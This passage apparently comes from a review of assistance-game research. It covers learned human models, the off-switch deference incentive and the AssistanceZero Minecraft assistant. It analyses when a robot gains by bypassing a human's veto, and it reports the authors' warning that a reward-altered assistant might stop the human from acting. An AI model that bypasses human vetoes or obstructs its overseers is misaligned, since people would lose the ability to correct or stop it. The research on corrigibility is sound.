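Here D measures how far the robot's model is from her real behaviour in the situations she visits, and c is larger when her behaviour points more clearly to one goal. Improving the model lowers the limit on the squared error in proportion to D, so halving D halves the limit.

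The result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward grows, it must not become attractive again as the reward grows further. This condition can fail even in a simple maze. In one of the paper's examples, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings, treated it as the true human, and had a robot infer where the pad was. As they moved the robot's model of the human from a near-perfect pilot towards this network, the robot's guesses steadily improved.

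The absence of sudden failures along the way is encouraging. But the robot's final model was the same network that produced the data, so the error there was bound to be small. The experiment also can't show how well a model of these ten players would work for an eleventh, and it only tested a goal that was a single number.

Skalse and Abate object that the bound measures how numerically close two reward functions are, even though two close reward functions can still rank everything in opposite order. They add that the bound assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

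The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues describe what happens on average when behaviour is well behaved, while Skalse and Abate describe the worst case over all possible goals. A designer who wants a useful assistant can reasonably rely on the average-case results. A guarantee about the off switch needs the worst-case results, because small differences can change the sign of the deference incentive Δ. In Neth's hotel example, a rate of misleading answers above about 1.2% made Δ negative.

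### An assistant that learns to build houses

The largest test of a learned human model in an assistance game is *AssistanceZero*, in which Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the player sees the blueprint, which appears as translucent blocks on her screen. The assistant sees the building site and everything she does, and the two can't talk.

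The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). Counting moving, placing and breaking, there are more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are usually available at once. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 for each wrong one, whoever makes it. The houses came from a collection designed by people, and the researchers kept some back for testing. The assistant needs little knowledge of the blueprint to help with some tasks, such as digging out the foundation once the player has outlined it, but much more to help with decorations.

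#### Eight simulated players

The researchers compared three ways to simulate the human they needed for training the assistant. First, they used reinforcement learning to train two players to finish houses as efficiently as possible. Second, they recorded five people over 18 games, half played alone and half with an experienced player helping, and trained networks to imitate them.

The third approach, piKL, combines imitation with planning. The simulated player looks ahead for moves that bring the house closer to completion, but concentrates on moves to which the imitation network assigns a high probability. The researchers made three imitation players and three piKL players, using the solo games, the assisted games or both.

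The table compares the main versions with real people. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on recordings of people playing alone, where lower is better.

| Simulated player | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
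| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.98, measured in natural logarithms, means that the model typically gave about a 14% probability to the move a person actually made. The PPO player typically gave that move a probability of about 1 in 200,000. The efficient players were far too good at the game to resemble people. The imitators predicted single moves best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. piKL was slightly less accurate on single moves but came much closer to human performance over a whole game. This is close to the middle course that Shah and colleagues had recommended six years earlier.

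Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated players and tested it with all of them. Assistants trained with the two efficient players did worst, and those trained with piKL players did best overall.

To simplify planning, a piKL player assumes that the other player will do nothing, so it never works out which move would best show the assistant its goal. Any teaching has to come from habits that the imitation network learned from the recordings.

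#### How the assistant learns and plans

The assistant uses a neural network that reads the history of the game and makes four predictions: which moves are promising for the assistant, how many points the pair will earn from here, which block belongs at each position in the blueprint, and what the human will do next. Training repeats a cycle:

1. Before each move, the assistant runs a search. It tries a move in imagination, draws a human response from its predictions, and works out what the site would look like.
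2. It can't see the blueprint, so it scores the imagined moves by averaging over the blueprints it considers possible. It repeats this 100 times and favours the moves the search tried most often.
3. After a batch of play, the researchers train the network against the true blueprints and the simulated human's actual moves. They also train it to suggest the moves that the search chose.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next batch.

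This approach separates working out what the human wants from deciding how to help. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, has to learn both at once from a noisy score. It mostly learned to leave the blocks alone, because its early guesses tended to lose points.

The best PPO assistant built about 7% of the house, and only after the researchers rewarded it solely for the blocks it placed itself. This small change, made for convenience in training, removed the shared goal on which the safety argument depends. The researchers warn that this version no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from acting in order to do the work itself.

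#### Results in simulation and with people

With the imitation player, AssistanceZero raised the share of the house completed from 70.8% to 79.8% and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training.

They then retrained the assistant with the piKL player and compared it with two assistants built more like today's commercial ones. The first predicts what the human would do next and does it, like an autocomplete tool. The second starts from the first and also imitates the experienced helper in the recordings.

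| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Autocomplete trained on an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the autocomplete assistant trained on an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert who couldn't see the blueprint. The order varied, and nobody told them which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of usefulness, they gave the autocomplete assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

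This is good evidence that a robot can learn to help real people from a modest set of recordings, even with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The comparison with commercial methods is weaker because the expert-trained assistant learned from only nine games and the researchers left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

### Corrections without an off switch

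Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others, although nobody had programmed it to do this.

The assistant learned from the broken block what the player wanted, much as a robot learns from a veto in the off-switch game. But the Minecraft player can't pause the assistant or veto a move in advance. She can only undo it afterwards, and removing a wrong block wins back the point it lost, so the mistakes she undoes do no lasting harm. The assistant also has no way to disable her corrections, so the game can't test whether it would have an incentive to.

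Laidlaw and colleagues report no test of shutdown, vetoes or deference. They use examples and participants' comments to describe how the assistant responded to corrections, but don't measure how often it accepted a correction or repeated the mistake.

### Predicting her next move and knowing what she would veto

A model can predict people very well overall and still predict vetoes badly, because vetoes are rare. Suppose a person makes 999 ordinary moves and then stops the robot once. Model A gives each ordinary move a probability of 20% and the veto a probability of 1%. Model B gives them 19% and 99%. Model A has the lower average log loss (1.61 against 1.66), even though it predicts almost no chance of the veto. The Minecraft recordings contain no vetoes, so a model trained on them would have no basis for predicting one.

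Better data could fix that, but even a perfect forecast of her vetoes would not show whether she is right to object. In the earlier example, the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. The robot could know that she will stop one proposal in five and still not know whether the ones she stops are the harmful ones.

| Which proposals she stops | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Δ |
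|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the bad ones | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| One in five, regardless of value | 4 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

The robot should wait for the first person and bypass the second. Even if it can predict exactly which proposals each of them would stop, it can't tell which proposals are bad without knowing what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to determine this.

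AssistanceZero avoids this obstacle because the researchers gave each player a blueprint to build. Since they knew each player's goal, they could distinguish it from her mistakes when training the human model. Shah and colleagues also assumed known goals. This assumption is reasonable in a game but much harder to satisfy for someone's career or medical care, where nobody has a full description of what the person wants.

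Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying their method to chatbots by having one language model play a user with a written task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. The tasks would again provide known goals, and in much greater variety. But the simulated user would object only when the language model predicted that a person would, so designers would still need to check its objections against those of real people.

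### Whether better prediction makes a robot safer

There is a strong practical case for learning the model of the human from data. Many of the failures in earlier sections came from a robot that misjudged the human, and a learned model can reduce such errors. In the original off-switch game, for example, a robot with μ = 10 and σ = 20 should defer to a Boltzmann-rational human if her β is at least 0.05. If her β is 0.1 but the robot assumes 0.04, it wrongly bypasses her. Recordings of her past decisions could correct the robot's estimate, as long as someone knows which of those decisions were right.

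The Minecraft results support the same view, since the simulated players that least resembled people produced the worst assistants. Supporters can also point out that the alternative to an imperfect learned model is usually a cruder assumed one, so the lack of a proof is a weak reason to reject learning.

The argument against relying on prediction is that it gives up the proof that justified trusting the off switch. That proof relied on perfect vetoes, which training a neural network on recordings doesn't guarantee. The network's accuracy is an average over familiar situations, so it may not hold in the unfamiliar ones an off switch is meant for.

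A robot that plans with the model can also make the model's errors worse. It searches for the action that scores best given the model's predictions, and an action can score well because a prediction is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that the person won't mind something, the robot has no reason to ask her about it. Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't cover this problem because it limits the average error in situations she reaches on her own, and a capable robot may take her into others.

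For everyday help, the practical case is stronger, because people needed fewer actions and could easily remove a misplaced block. The experiments so far have not tested the off switch. Researchers could do so fairly directly by adding a veto and some irreversible mistakes to the Minecraft game, then checking whether assistants trained with more accurate human models also wait for the player more often when they should.

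### Verdict

*AssistanceZero* doesn't test deference, since it has no off switch or veto. The original proof of deference doesn't apply to a learned human model, because such a model doesn't guarantee that the human stops exactly the bad actions, or that the robot knows which actions the human will stop.

The benefit to the human is **kept under two new conditions**. The learned model has to resemble the people the robot will help, and the designers need some information about goals beyond what behaviour alone can supply. When Laidlaw and colleagues met both conditions, the assistant saved real players work, though it helped them less than a human expert did.

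The robot's incentive to hide information is **not tested**, because the assistant has no means of hiding the building site from the player.
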